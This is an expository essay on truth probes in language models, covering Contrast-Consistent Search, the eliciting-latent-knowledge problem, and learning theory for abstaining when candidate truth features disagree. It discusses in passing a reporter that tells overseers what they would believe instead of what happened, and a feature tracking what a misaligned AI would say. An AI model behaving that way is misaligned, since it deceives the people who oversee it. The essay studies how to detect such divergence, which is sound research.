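# Abstaining when candidate truth features in a language model disagree

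## Truth-like features and what to do when they disagree

A large language model processes text as long lists of numbers, some of which carry information about whether a statement is true. Researchers can train a small classifier to read that information directly from the numbers, which might reveal it even when the model's written answer is wrong or misleading.

A search of this kind can return several features that all behave as truth would. One may follow the model's own belief, in the loose sense of what its internal computation treats as true, and another may follow what a human would say. Both can match every answer people can check and still differ on questions nobody can check yet. One response is to look for grounds for picking the right candidate. A more cautious response is to treat the disagreement as a warning and abstain. The system then gives no answer, and its operators pass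 the question to someone else, investigate it or refuse it.

### Activations and probes

A model's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. The model computes them in a stack of layers, and each layer produces one list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually read the list at the last token of a statement, because by then the model can use the whole text.

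A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes such a list and returns a probability. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical recipe. They collect statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France", subtract the average activation from each statement's activation, and fit a list of weights w so that

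p(true) = σ(w · h)

Here h is the centred activation and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The weights w define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

In the same experiments, probes from different layers agreed on one kind of statement and disagreed on another. Probes trained on plain statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. At layers 4 to 10, however, they scored true negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", as false, and false ones as true. The middle-layer probes handled both kinds well. Someone with labels only for plain statements would have had no reason to prefer a middle layer to an early one. The remedy here is to label some negated statements as well, which is easy for statements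 about cities.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

A probe trained on human labels has the same limits as the people who wrote them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that uses no labels and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The method starts from yes/no questions and does not use their correct answers. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", it builds a contrast pair, with one text answering "Yes" and the other "No". The model processes both, and the researchers record the activations. The texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true, and only the difference in truth is of interest. To remove the difference in wording, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" text's activation,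 and does the same for the "No" texts.

It then looks for a linear probe that gives sensible probabilities to these pairs. Write p⁺ for the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ for the probability that the "No" text is true. Training minimizes the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency penalty = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence penalty = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

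Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 to "Yes" and p⁻ = 0.2 to "No". The consistency penalty is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. The method needs the confidence penalty because a probe that gave 0.5 to everything would be useless but have no consistency penalty. The confidence penalty for such a probe is 0.25 on every pair. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 here, and answers "yes" if the average is above 0.5.

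Even successful training doesn't establish which of the probe's answers means "true", because a consistent probe with true and false swapped throughout incurs the same penalties as the correct one. Burns and colleagues described a way to settle this in principle, using statements joined by "and", but in their evaluation they reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. This favors CCS somewhat, because a score chosen that way cannot fall below 50%.

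The results surprised many researchers at the time. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right on 71.2% of questions. Asking the same models directly, with an adjustment to balance the two possible answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. The averages exclude a sixth tested model because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. The researchers also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. In a model called UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. It is less clear that this shows the model had information its answers didn't reflect, since a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, and the prefix may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual.

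CCS is now mainly of historical interest. Later tests found it unreliable because it tends to pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the data. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) argued this, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found it again for a wider range of methods. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, presents a successor that drops the probe and searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. This method matched training on dataset labels in three benchmarks, but it cannot draw out a concept that is not already salient to the model. Neither method has a built-in way to specify whose idea of truth to find.

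### Burns's case for a short list of candidates

Features other than truth can also be consistent under negation. Someone who thinks a statement is true will usually think its negation is false, so a feature that tracks what humans would say passes the same test as one that tracks the model's own belief. A "truth-like feature" is any quantity in the activations that is consistent in this way. Burns and his co-authors did not discuss this problem in their paper, but Burns did so separately, in an argument about future models that know things humans do not.

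The argument rests on four hypotheses. The first is that a model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features. Representing whether a claim is true, or whether a person would think it true, helps a model predict text, but representing whether Bill Gates would think it true rarely helps. The second is that researchers can list these features. They would find one with a method like CCS, then search for another that is also consistent but uncorrelated with the first, and repeat until they find no more.

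The third hypothesis is that the model's actual belief is on the list. Burns reasoned that a good enough predictor, shown a series of very hard questions with correct answers, should predict that the next answer will also be correct. To use that prediction, it has to represent which answers are correct, including answers that no human knows. If the belief is on the list, little further information is needed to identify it. Burns imagined 1 to 3 bits (2, 4 or 8 candidates) and thought that even 10 bits (1,024 candidates) would probably make little difference.

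Burns's fourth hypothesis was that researchers could determine the remaining bits without labels. He proposed this as a way to choose a candidate and did not suggest abstaining. His main example was a model with two truth-like features, its own belief and a human-belief feature. On questions that only a superhuman model could answer, the human-belief feature should be near 50/50 because humans don't know the answer, while the model's belief should be confidently "true" or "false". Researchers would then trust the feature that stays confident.

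One worry about this test is that people are often confident and wrong, especially if someone has deceived them. Burns replied that researchers can choose the test questions and use only ones on which people plainly have no opinion. That seems adequate for the two-feature case. It helps less with a third candidate Burns considered, a feature tracking what a misaligned AI system would say, because that feature could be as confident as the model's belief. He sketched a different test for that case, based on whether a system's internal representations make it possible to predict when it lies.

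The weakest point of this approach is probably the number of candidate features, which could be very large. If a model stored each of d unrelated facts along its own axis, with +1 for the statement and −1 for its negation, any pattern of signs across those axes would define a direction that gives every statement and its negation opposite values. There are 2^d such patterns, or more than a million for 20 facts. Labels would fix the signs only for facts that people can check, so half of the remaining directions would classify any given uncheckable statement as true and half as false. Abstaining would work no better than choosing in such a model, because the candidates would disagree about every statement that people couldn't check. Real models are unlikely to store facts so separately, but they may well store blocks of related claims, such as those that one political party accepts and another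 rejects, and the number of possible directions would double with each block.

Evidence is mixed on whether models represent truth the same way across tasks. Burns and colleagues found that a CCS probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, which suggests one shared representation. More recently, however, Poulis and colleagues report that truth directions depend on the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt, and *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) finds that the directions for correct answers in different tasks are nearly at right angles to each other. These findings do not directly refute Burns and colleagues. A model could have many task-specific directions, such as one for arithmetic and one for geography, but few that conflict on the same question.

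It is also uncertain whether a model's belief is on the list at all. Burns guessed that the models of the time represented roughly "what a human would say is true" and nothing beyond it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters, and the trained models identified themselves as the character 98.4% of the time. The researchers then gave them false claims that the character would have accepted, such as "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, training moved the truth probe's score on such claims by only 0.05, so the probe was not simply tracking what the character would say. But people today know the answer to every statement in that test, so a feature that tracked informed modern opinion would have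 given the same readings as one that tracked the model's own belief.

### Why checkable answers run out

The same limit applies to any amount of labeling. A trusted label removes a candidate only if the candidate gets that question wrong. If two candidates agree on every checkable question, each label removes both or neither. Thousands of correct labels can therefore fail to settle the choice between them, even though that choice may require only one bit of information.

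This is a version of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the older problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including facts that people cannot observe. ELK is hard because a model trained on answers that people can check may learn to report what people would conclude, which earns the same score in training.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and a second component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple situations in which they can tell what happened. The reporter might become a "direct translator", which converts the system's understanding into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The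 two give identical answers throughout training. Their answers differ when someone tampers with the camera so skillfully that no viewer could tell, which is when an honest answer matters most. Labeling errors favor the human simulator, because it reproduces people's mistakes and so fits the flawed labels better.

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work even in the worst case. Burns and colleagues treat the problem as an empirical one on which current models allow some progress. Under both approaches, checking more answers of the kind that people can already check will not separate the remaining candidates, and this is the point relevant to abstention.

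### Choosing, combining or flagging

Suppose two candidates have survived, and on some question one gives a probability of 0.95 for "yes" and the other gives 0.50. A developer could choose one candidate and follow it everywhere, as Burns proposed. This answers every question, but a wrong choice produces errors that nobody can notice. A developer could also combine the candidates, for instance by averaging them, which here gives 0.725 and so a "yes". Or the developer could set a limit on how far the candidates may differ, say 0.3, and flag the question because the gap of 0.45 exceeds that limit.

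Flagging has the advantage that nobody needs to know which candidate is right, but it withholds answers, and Burns's 50/50 observation suggests that it could withhold many useful ones. If a human-belief feature stays near 50% on superhuman questions while the model's belief is confident, the two will normally differ by almost 50 percentage points on those questions. A strict limit on the difference would then flag most of the answers that make a superhuman model worth consulting.

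To put numbers on these trade-offs, suppose a system faces 10,000 yes/no questions. People can verify the answers to 9,000 of them (the checkable questions) but not yet to the other 1,000 (the frontier questions). Developers search the model's activations for truth-like features and discard any that gets a checkable question wrong. This leaves 2, 4 or 8 surviving candidates, matching Burns's 1, 2 or 3 bits. Two candidates might be the model's belief and a human-belief feature, while four or eight could also include features that track what some other person or system would say. These figures are illustrative, and no one has counted the surviving candidates in a real model of this kind. Because the survivors all answer every checkable question correctly, they can disagree only on the frontier questions.

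## Why unanimous candidates give correct answers, and under what assumption

The surviving candidates may agree on many of the 1,000 frontier questions, and a system that abstains only when they disagree would answer those. Nobody can check these answers, so we need an argument for trusting them.

The argument comes from learning theory, the mathematical study of what a system can learn from examples. A hypothesis is a rule that gives an answer to every possible question, so each candidate feature counts as one. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, use a definition that they credit to Mitchell (1977). Given a list of hypotheses and some labeled examples, the version space is the set of hypotheses on the list that classify every example correctly. The surviving candidates are the version space that remains after the 9,000 checkable questions.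 The argument also needs an assumption called realizability, which is that one hypothesis on the original list is correct about every question. Two steps then suffice:

1. The correct hypothesis classifies every labeled example correctly, so it is in the version space.
2. If every hypothesis in the version space gives the same answer to a question, the correct one gives that answer too, so the answer is correct.

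Neither step involves probability, so the guarantee holds for any question, including one that an adversary picked to cause an error. Most guarantees in machine learning hold only if new questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning the same source in the same proportions. Not needing this condition is the guarantee's main advantage here, because frontier questions differ from checkable ones by definition.

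The guarantee depends only on the correct candidate being in the version space. If it is, agreement among a hundred candidates is no more reliable than agreement between two. Adding a doubtful candidate can therefore never cause a wrong answer, although it can cause more abstentions.

Realizability is a strong assumption for a language model. Under Burns's third hypothesis, the candidates include the model's own belief, which can be wrong. If that belief is the target, the two steps show only that a unanimous answer matches what the model believes. Developers who discard every candidate that gets a checkable question wrong might also discard the model's belief, since most models would get at least one of 9,000 questions wrong.

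### Learning that allows "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) formalized this kind of caution in *Knows What It Knows*. They were interested in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and its choices determine what it sees next. In one example, an agent repeatedly crosses a network and looks for the lowest-cost route. Each link is described by three known numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, but the agent does not know the weights.

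Suppose the agent has found that a link described by [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and a link described by [1, 0, 0] costs 1. A link described by [0, 1, 1] must then cost 2, because its description is the difference between the first two, so every set of weights that fits the data gives that cost. A link described by [0, 0, 1] could cost anything. An agent that guessed weights of 1, 1 and 1 would fit the data and keep to a route costing 13 forever, although another route costs 12. An agent that separates known costs from unknown ones has a reason to try the unexplored link, which turns out to cost 0.

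In the general framework, called "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK), an adversary picks the correct hypothesis from a known list and then presents questions one at a time, in any order. The learner either answers each question or says "I don't know". A single wrong answer makes the run a failure. The learner sees the correct answer only after saying "I don't know", and there must be a limit on how often it says so, however long the run lasts.

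The enumeration algorithm meets these conditions when the list is finite and the labels are error-free. It starts with the whole list of hypotheses as its version space. For each question, it collects the answers of all remaining hypotheses. If they all agree, it gives that answer. Otherwise, it abstains, receives the correct answer, and removes every hypothesis that answered wrongly.

Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, because two hypotheses that disagree on a yes/no question cannot both be right. The correct hypothesis always stays, so an algorithm that starts with |H| hypotheses can abstain at most |H| − 1 times.

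A list of hypotheses can be much shorter than the list of possible questions. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one unknown patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second unknown patron is there to keep the peace. Ten patrons can form 1,024 different groups, and an owner who memorized outcomes might have to see all of them. But there are only 90 ways to pick the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm would abstain at most 89 times before it could predict every evening's outcome correctly.

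The limit of |H| − 1 is the worst case, in which each flagged question has only one dissenting candidate and that candidate is always wrong. If each flagged question split the remaining candidates evenly, every label would remove half of them, and 10 labels would reduce 1,024 candidates to one. This is why Burns could regard 10 bits as a small amount of missing information, but it is small only if someone can find and label 10 questions that split the remaining candidates evenly.

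### Permitting a few mistakes

A learner that may never be wrong can have to abstain often. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied how far the number of abstentions falls if the learner may make up to k mistakes. In an extreme example, exactly one of 1,024 possible inputs has the answer "yes", and the learner does not know which. A learner that may never be wrong might have to abstain 1,023 times, but one that is allowed a single mistake can answer "no" every time until it is wrong, after which it knows the answer for every input.

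Their general method counts the candidates on the minority side of each question. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates and one mistake is permitted. If the minority has fewer than 32 candidates (the square root of 1,024), the algorithm gives the majority's answer, and otherwise it abstains. Every abstention before the first mistake removes at least 32 candidates, so there can be at most 32 of these. If a majority answer it gives is wrong, only the minority of fewer than 32 candidates remains, and the ordinary enumeration algorithm can handle them with fewer than 32 further abstentions.

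The general limit for k mistakes is

(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1))

which gives 2 × 32 = 64 for 1,024 candidates and one mistake, compared with 1,023 when no mistakes are allowed. Two permitted mistakes bring it down to about 30. With 10 permitted mistakes the algorithm never needs to abstain, because it can follow the majority every time and each mistake removes at least half of the candidates. Sayedi and colleagues also note that adjusting the threshold as the run proceeds lowers the limit for one mistake to about √(2|H|), or 45 for 1,024 candidates. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, later gave a method that is optimal, among methods that do not randomize, for any particular list of hypotheses and any number of permitted mistakes.

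This matters much less for short lists. With four candidates, the general limit is 4 abstentions if one mistake is allowed, while plain enumeration needs only 3 and makes no mistakes. With eight candidates, the limit is 5 abstentions, compared with 7 for enumeration. If Burns was right that only a handful of candidates survive, tolerating mistakes gains little.

### What changes when no label arrives

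These limits apply to the number of labels a learner needs, but frontier questions do not come with labels. Suppose two candidates disagree on 400 of the 1,000 frontier questions. If someone supplied the correct answer after the first flag, the system would drop the wrong candidate and answer the other 999 questions. Without that answer, both candidates remain, so the system flags all 400 questions and keeps flagging later ones at a similar rate. The number of flags then depends on how often the candidates disagree, and the |H| − 1 limit no longer applies.

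The version that permits mistakes depends even more on labels. Balsubramani (2015) points out in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that it requires the true label after every question, including those it answers. Frontier questions have no such labels, so the algorithm's mistakes would go undetected. If the correct candidate belonged to a minority of 20 out of 1,024, the algorithm would side with the majority and give a wrong answer to that question and every similar one. An allowance of one mistake could not be enforced, because nobody could tell when the algorithm had used it up.

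Balsubramani also describes an abstention as a disguised request for a label. The enumeration algorithm appears independently in active learning, where the learner chooses which examples people should label. This suggests having people label flagged questions, since one trustworthy label on a flagged question always removes at least one candidate. If eight candidates survive, seven such labels are enough to leave only one. Each label might require a long experiment or years of waiting for the outcome, but it would remain useful for every later question.

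The labels would have to be right, since one incorrect label could permanently remove the correct candidate. Li and colleagues have a slower method for cases where candidates give probabilities and outcomes are partly random. It compares two candidates by adding up each one's squared errors on the questions where they differ substantially, and it discards the worse one only after many such questions. If two candidates always differ by 0.45, as 0.95 and 0.50 do, and one of them is close to right, Li and colleagues' formula requires about 120 observed outcomes to keep the chance of discarding the better candidate below 5%.

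The same work suggests that agreement also limits the error when candidates give probabilities instead of a plain "yes" or "no", again assuming that one of them is correct. If two candidates differ by at most 0.3 and one has exactly the right probability, their midpoint is off by at most 0.15.

### The consistent selective strategy

El-Yaniv and Wiener's setting is closer to the frontier case because the learner receives a fixed set of labeled examples and no labels afterwards. They judge the learner by its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, which is the error rate on those answers. A learner that refuses every question makes no errors but has no coverage, so the difficulty is to keep the risk low while still answering some questions.

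Their consistent selective strategy uses the labeled examples to find the version space, answers wherever all its members agree, and abstains everywhere else. Under realizability, its selective risk is zero by the two-step argument. They also prove that no strategy guaranteed to avoid errors can have higher coverage. If another strategy answers "yes" to a question on which two surviving hypotheses disagree, one of those hypotheses predicts "no" and fits all the labels just as well as the other. That hypothesis could be the correct one, which would make the answer wrong, so the strategy is not guaranteed to avoid errors.

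This proof covers only strategies that work from the labels and the list of hypotheses. A developer could answer more often if they had some other reason to favor one candidate, such as Burns's test of which feature stays confident on superhuman questions, or if they accepted a small chance of error. Balsubramani makes the point about accepting error when discussing the theorem, which compares the strategy only with others that are certain to make no errors.

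How much would the strategy answer? For a finite list of |F| hypotheses and m labeled examples drawn independently from one distribution, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

The proof considers every possible group of hypotheses. Suppose the members of some group disagree with one another on more than a small fraction ε of questions. The m training examples probably include at least one of those questions, and any such example would rule out at least one member of the group. So the full group is unlikely to remain after training. There are 2^|F| possible groups, and adding up their probabilities of remaining produces the term |F| × ln 2.

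If the search began with 1,024 candidates and used 9,000 labeled examples, the formula gives coverage of at least 92% with 95% confidence. Starting with eight candidates raises the minimum coverage to 99.9%. The formula counts the candidates on the list before any labels are used, because that number determines how many could have survived by luck. El-Yaniv and Wiener also construct a case where the loss of coverage grows in proportion to the length of the list, so no general formula could be much better.

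A developer who picked any one of the survivors from the original 1,024 candidates would have an error rate of at most 0.11% on familiar questions, again with 95% confidence. This follows from a standard result that the same paper cites. The strategy that never errs might leave almost 8% of these questions unanswered to avoid errors on about one in a thousand. Few people would accept that trade for questions that resemble the training examples. It is more attractive for frontier questions, where the 0.11% limit no longer applies and a wrong candidate could be wrong about everything.

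### Coverage on unfamiliar questions

The coverage formula does not apply to frontier questions either, because it assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. The zero-error guarantee holds for questions from any distribution, as long as realizability holds. In the running example, two surviving candidates could give opposite answers to all 1,000 frontier questions. The strategy would then make no errors on them, but only because it would abstain every time.

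Later research keeps the same separation. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) considers a learner that trains on examples from one distribution and is then tested on questions from any other source, including an adversary. Some abstention is unavoidable. If all the training examples were copies of a single input, for instance, the learner would have no basis for answering anything else. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) describes the resulting framework, PQ learning, as limiting both errors under the new distribution and abstentions under the old one. The framework sets no general limit on abstentions under the new distribution.

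Without the limit on abstentions under the old distribution, the framework would be trivial, because a learner that always abstained would satisfy the limit on errors, as *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) observes. Earlier models required strong absolute limits on both errors and abstentions. These limits could be met for some kinds of hypothesis but, according to the 2021 paper, not for others as simple as "the answer is yes inside this rectangle".

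The basic position has not changed since. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes that a guarantee that holds under arbitrary changes in the questions requires either making assumptions about their structure or being willing to abstain on some of them. For truth-like features, theory can therefore support the accuracy of unanimous answers, but only measurements on real frontier questions could show how many answers would be unanimous.

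### Why the list of candidates has to be short

So far, the list of candidates has been finite. Keeping every linear probe that fits the labels makes it more likely that the correct one is included, but there are infinitely many such probes, and the strategy can then fail to answer anything.

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this with a two-dimensional example. Two arcs bulge toward each other without touching. All the points on one arc are "true" and all those on the other are "false", so many straight lines separate them. On each side, the region where every consistent line agrees is a polygon whose corners are training points. The polygon meets the arc only at its corners, so a new point will almost certainly fall outside the polygon, and the strategy will reject it. More labels add corners, but new points will still almost certainly fall between them, so coverage is zero however many labels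 there are.

The arcs are an unusually bad arrangement, but language-model activations have so many dimensions that the same problem arises without any special arrangement. El-Yaniv and Wiener give a test that avoids listing all the probes. It adds the new point to the labeled examples as "true" and checks whether some linear boundary still separates all the true points from all the false ones, then repeats the check with the point labeled "false". If a boundary exists in both cases, two consistent probes disagree about the point and the strategy must reject it.

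A straight line can split three points on a flat sheet into "true" and "false" in any way, as long as the points do not all lie on one line. With four points, some splits are impossible. In general, a linear boundary in d dimensions can split d + 1 points in any way if they are in general position, which roughly means that no point is an exact combination of the others. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a linear boundary can split 4,097 such points in any way.

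Suppose the candidates are all the linear probes that fit 1,000 labeled activations in general position. Adding a new activation makes 1,001, far below 4,097, so some of these probes classify it as true and others as false. The test therefore rejects it. The test would also reject every other new activation in general position, even one from a slightly reworded training statement.

With all 9,000 labels from the running example, the counting argument no longer rules out unanimity, but nothing guarantees that unanimity will be common. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for data from a fixed number of bell-shaped clusters, the loss of coverage shrinks roughly as (log m)^(d²) / m. This is encouraging in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions the exponent is almost 17 million, which no realistic number of labels could offset.

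Part of the trouble is that a true/false label carries little information, only which side of the boundary a point is on. In the network example, each observation was an exact cost, so as many independent observations as there are weights would determine all the weights. Likewise, 4,096 independent exact scores would determine a probe with 4,096 weights.

Developers could admit fewer probes, for example only those that leave a wide gap between true and false statements. Sayedi and colleagues give a method for this case, but Balsubramani notes that the number of permitted mistakes has to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions to keep the number of abstentions reasonable. Developers could also use a subtler rule for abstaining than plain disagreement. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) does so because abstaining at every point of disagreement works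 poorly for many infinite sets of hypotheses, but its method requires knowing the distribution of ordinary inputs.

Abstaining on disagreement therefore needs a short list of candidates, and labels alone will not produce one. We would have one if Burns's first two hypotheses hold, so that models represent only a few truth-like features and researchers can find them all. Training ten probes from different random starting points also gives a short list, but there is no particular reason to expect it to include the correct probe, and without that probe a unanimous answer is not guaranteed to be correct. The central difficulty with the strategy seems to be that shortening the list yields more answers but makes it more likely that the correct candidate is missing. The full set of probes is the most likely to satisfy realizability, but it gives almost no answers.

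### When no candidate is perfect

Real labels contain errors, and real candidates get some checkable questions wrong, so the strict rule could leave the version space empty. The enumeration algorithm would reveal this, since running out of hypotheses proves that the correct one was never on the list or that a label was wrong, but it could do nothing further.

*Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) relaxes the rule so that no hypothesis has to be perfect, which is what "agnostic" means here. The strategy finds the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, keeps every other hypothesis whose error rate is within a set margin of the lowest, and answers only where all of these agree. With high probability, the best hypothesis on the training distribution is among those kept. When it is, every answer the strategy gives matches that hypothesis's answer. This guarantee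 is weaker than zero error, because the best hypothesis may be wrong on some of the questions the system answers.

With 9,000 labels, eight candidates and 95% confidence, the proof requires a margin of up to 35 percentage points. A candidate that got a third of the checkable questions wrong could therefore stay on the list with one that got none wrong. For linear probes on 4,096 numbers, the margin exceeds 100 points, so the strategy would keep every probe and answer no questions.

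In practice, El-Yaniv and Wiener replace the fixed margin with a graded measure called the disbelief index. For each question, they retrain the classifier while forcing it to give the opposite answer, and record how much its training error rises. The larger the rise, the more strongly the labels support the original answer. The system should abstain first on the questions with the smallest rise, because the labels hardly constrain their answers.

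The experiments tested an approximate version with linear classifiers on six standard medical datasets, using 100 training examples and 200 test examples in each of 500 repetitions. The usual approach is to abstain on points close to the decision boundary. The disbelief index did better on five datasets and about equally well on the sixth, hepatitis. On the Pima dataset, the usual approach never brought the error rate below 8%, however much it abstained, while the disbelief index brought it steadily down to zero. These were small problems, and the training and test examples came from the same source.

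The agnostic guarantee is much less useful on frontier questions. Unanimous answers would still match those of the best candidate, but "best" means the one with the fewest errors on questions like the checkable ones. That candidate could easily be a human-belief feature, since labeling errors favor it.

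## Measuring disagreement between probes and setting a threshold

Learning theory treats each candidate as a rule that answers "yes" or "no", but real probes return scores, and two probes' scores are not directly comparable. One probe may have true and false swapped, and another may look more confident only because its weights are larger. Developers therefore have to correct any swapped signs, convert the scores to probabilities and measure how far apart the candidates are. They also have to check that the gap is not a chance result of training and decide how large a gap to flag.

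### Fixing the sign

CCS and similar methods cannot distinguish a probe from its flipped copy, which gives 1 − p wherever the original gives p. The two give opposite answers to every question, so a developer comparing them directly would flag every question. Developers also need to fix each probe's sign before discarding any candidates, because a flipped copy of a perfect candidate gets all 9,000 checkable questions wrong.

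Labels make it easy to decide which end of a probe's scale means "true". *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* calls this step "truth-disambiguation" and picks whichever assignment is right more than half the time. Canavan and colleagues pick the assignment with the higher AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and flipping a probe turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it works even for a probe whose scores all lie above 0.5.

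Other methods don't need labels. Burns and colleagues note that if a probe puts two statements in opposite classes, one of them should be false, so joining them with "and" should give a false statement. Whichever class the probe assigns to the joined statement is then the "false" class. This works only if the model and the probe handle compound statements properly. Canavan and colleagues built an ensemble of many probes by adding them one at a time. Each new probe got a weight of +1 if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. This stops the probes from cancelling each other out, but it aligns them only with one another, so they could all be reversed.

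Each probe should keep the same sign for all questions. Poulis and colleagues trained early-layer probes that were right about plain statements and wrong about negated ones. If a developer chose the sign of these probes separately for negated statements, they would agree with the middle-layer probes, and the developer would miss a real disagreement.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Suppose a probe's weighted sum for a statement is 1. The sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.73. A second probe with the same direction but weights three times as large would have a sum of 3 and a probability of 0.95. The two probes have the same boundary between true and false, yet their probabilities differ by 22 percentage points. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) observes that the confidence of a linear CCS probe depends only on the size of its weights.

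*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that applying a sigmoid to a probe's scores does not calibrate them. A probe is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier gives "Paris is in France" a score of 5.2 and "Paris is in Belarus" a score of 0.1, but these numbers alone do not show how often predictions with such scores are correct.

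The usual remedy, known as Platt scaling, is to take checkable questions that played no part in training the probe and fit two numbers, a and b, so that

p(true) = σ(a × score + b)

matches the labels as closely as possible. This also fixes the sign, because a comes out negative for a flipped probe.

This fit fails if a probe separates all the true calibration statements from all the false ones. Increasing *a* then always improves the fit, so *a* grows without limit and every probability approaches 0 or 1. This would happen to all the surviving candidates in the running example, because they answer every checkable question correctly. The size of a gap would then carry no more information than a comparison of yes/no answers. Developers can avoid this by limiting *a* or by keeping candidates that make a few mistakes, as real candidates probably will.

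A more serious problem is that calibration describes how often a probe is right on one set of questions. Suppose a human-belief feature gives 0.9 to 1,000 checkable statements, of which 900 are true. The feature is perfectly calibrated on those statements, but this reflects how reliable people are about things they can check. On frontier questions, statements with the same score might be true only half the time, and we would have no labels to detect this. The calibration of two candidates could also drift by different amounts, which might create a gap between their scores or hide one. Calibrated scores are still better than raw ones, but a gap of 0.3 may not mean the same thing on a frontier question as on a checkable one.

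### Four measures of disagreement

Suppose there are k candidates, with calibrated probabilities p₁ to pₖ for a "yes" answer to some question. A developer could use any of the following measures:

- **Different answers.** Flag the question if the highest probability is above 0.5 and the lowest is below 0.5.
- **Opposite confident answers.** Flag it if the highest probability is at least c and the lowest is at most 1 − c, where c might be 0.9.
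- **Range.** Flag it if the highest probability minus the lowest exceeds a threshold, say 0.3.
- **Jensen-Shannon divergence.** Flag it if the divergence exceeds a threshold, say 0.1 bits.

The divergence uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a probability is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 bits when p is 0 or 1. The divergence is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the candidates' entropies:

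divergence = H(average of p₁, …, pₖ) − average of H(p₁), …, H(pₖ)

The disagreement measure is zero when all the candidates give the same probability. For two candidates, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when one gives a probability of 1 and the other gives 0.

For the pair (0.95, 0.50), the average probability is 0.725, which has an entropy of 0.85 bits. The two candidates' own entropies are 0.29 and 1 bit, which average 0.64. The divergence is therefore about 0.21 bits. The same calculation for two other pairs gives the following results:

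| Probabilities | Different answers | Opposite confident answers | Range | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | Flag | Flag | 0.90: flag | 0.71 bits: flag |
| 0.95 and 0.50 | No flag (tie) | No flag | 0.45: flag | 0.21 bits: flag |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | Flag | No flag | 0.04: no flag | 0.001 bits: no flag |

The simplest rule does badly here. It flags the third pair, even though both candidates give probabilities close to 0.5, and it flags the second pair if the lower probability is 0.49 but not if it is 0.51.

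The second pair matters most, because Burns expected this pattern when a model has information that people lack. A rule that requires opposite confident answers misses this pair and flags only cases where people would be confidently wrong, such as when someone has tampered with the camera in the diamond example.

The range and the divergence seem better suited to flagging questions than this stricter rule, because the purpose of the flag is to avoid having to choose between candidates. Developers do not know which candidate is which, so the confident one could be a feature that tracks what a misaligned system would say, and the stricter rule would let its answer through. The stricter rule does have an advantage when the human-belief feature is only uncertain. That uncertainty gives no reason to doubt the other candidate, and flagging the question withholds an answer that may well be right.

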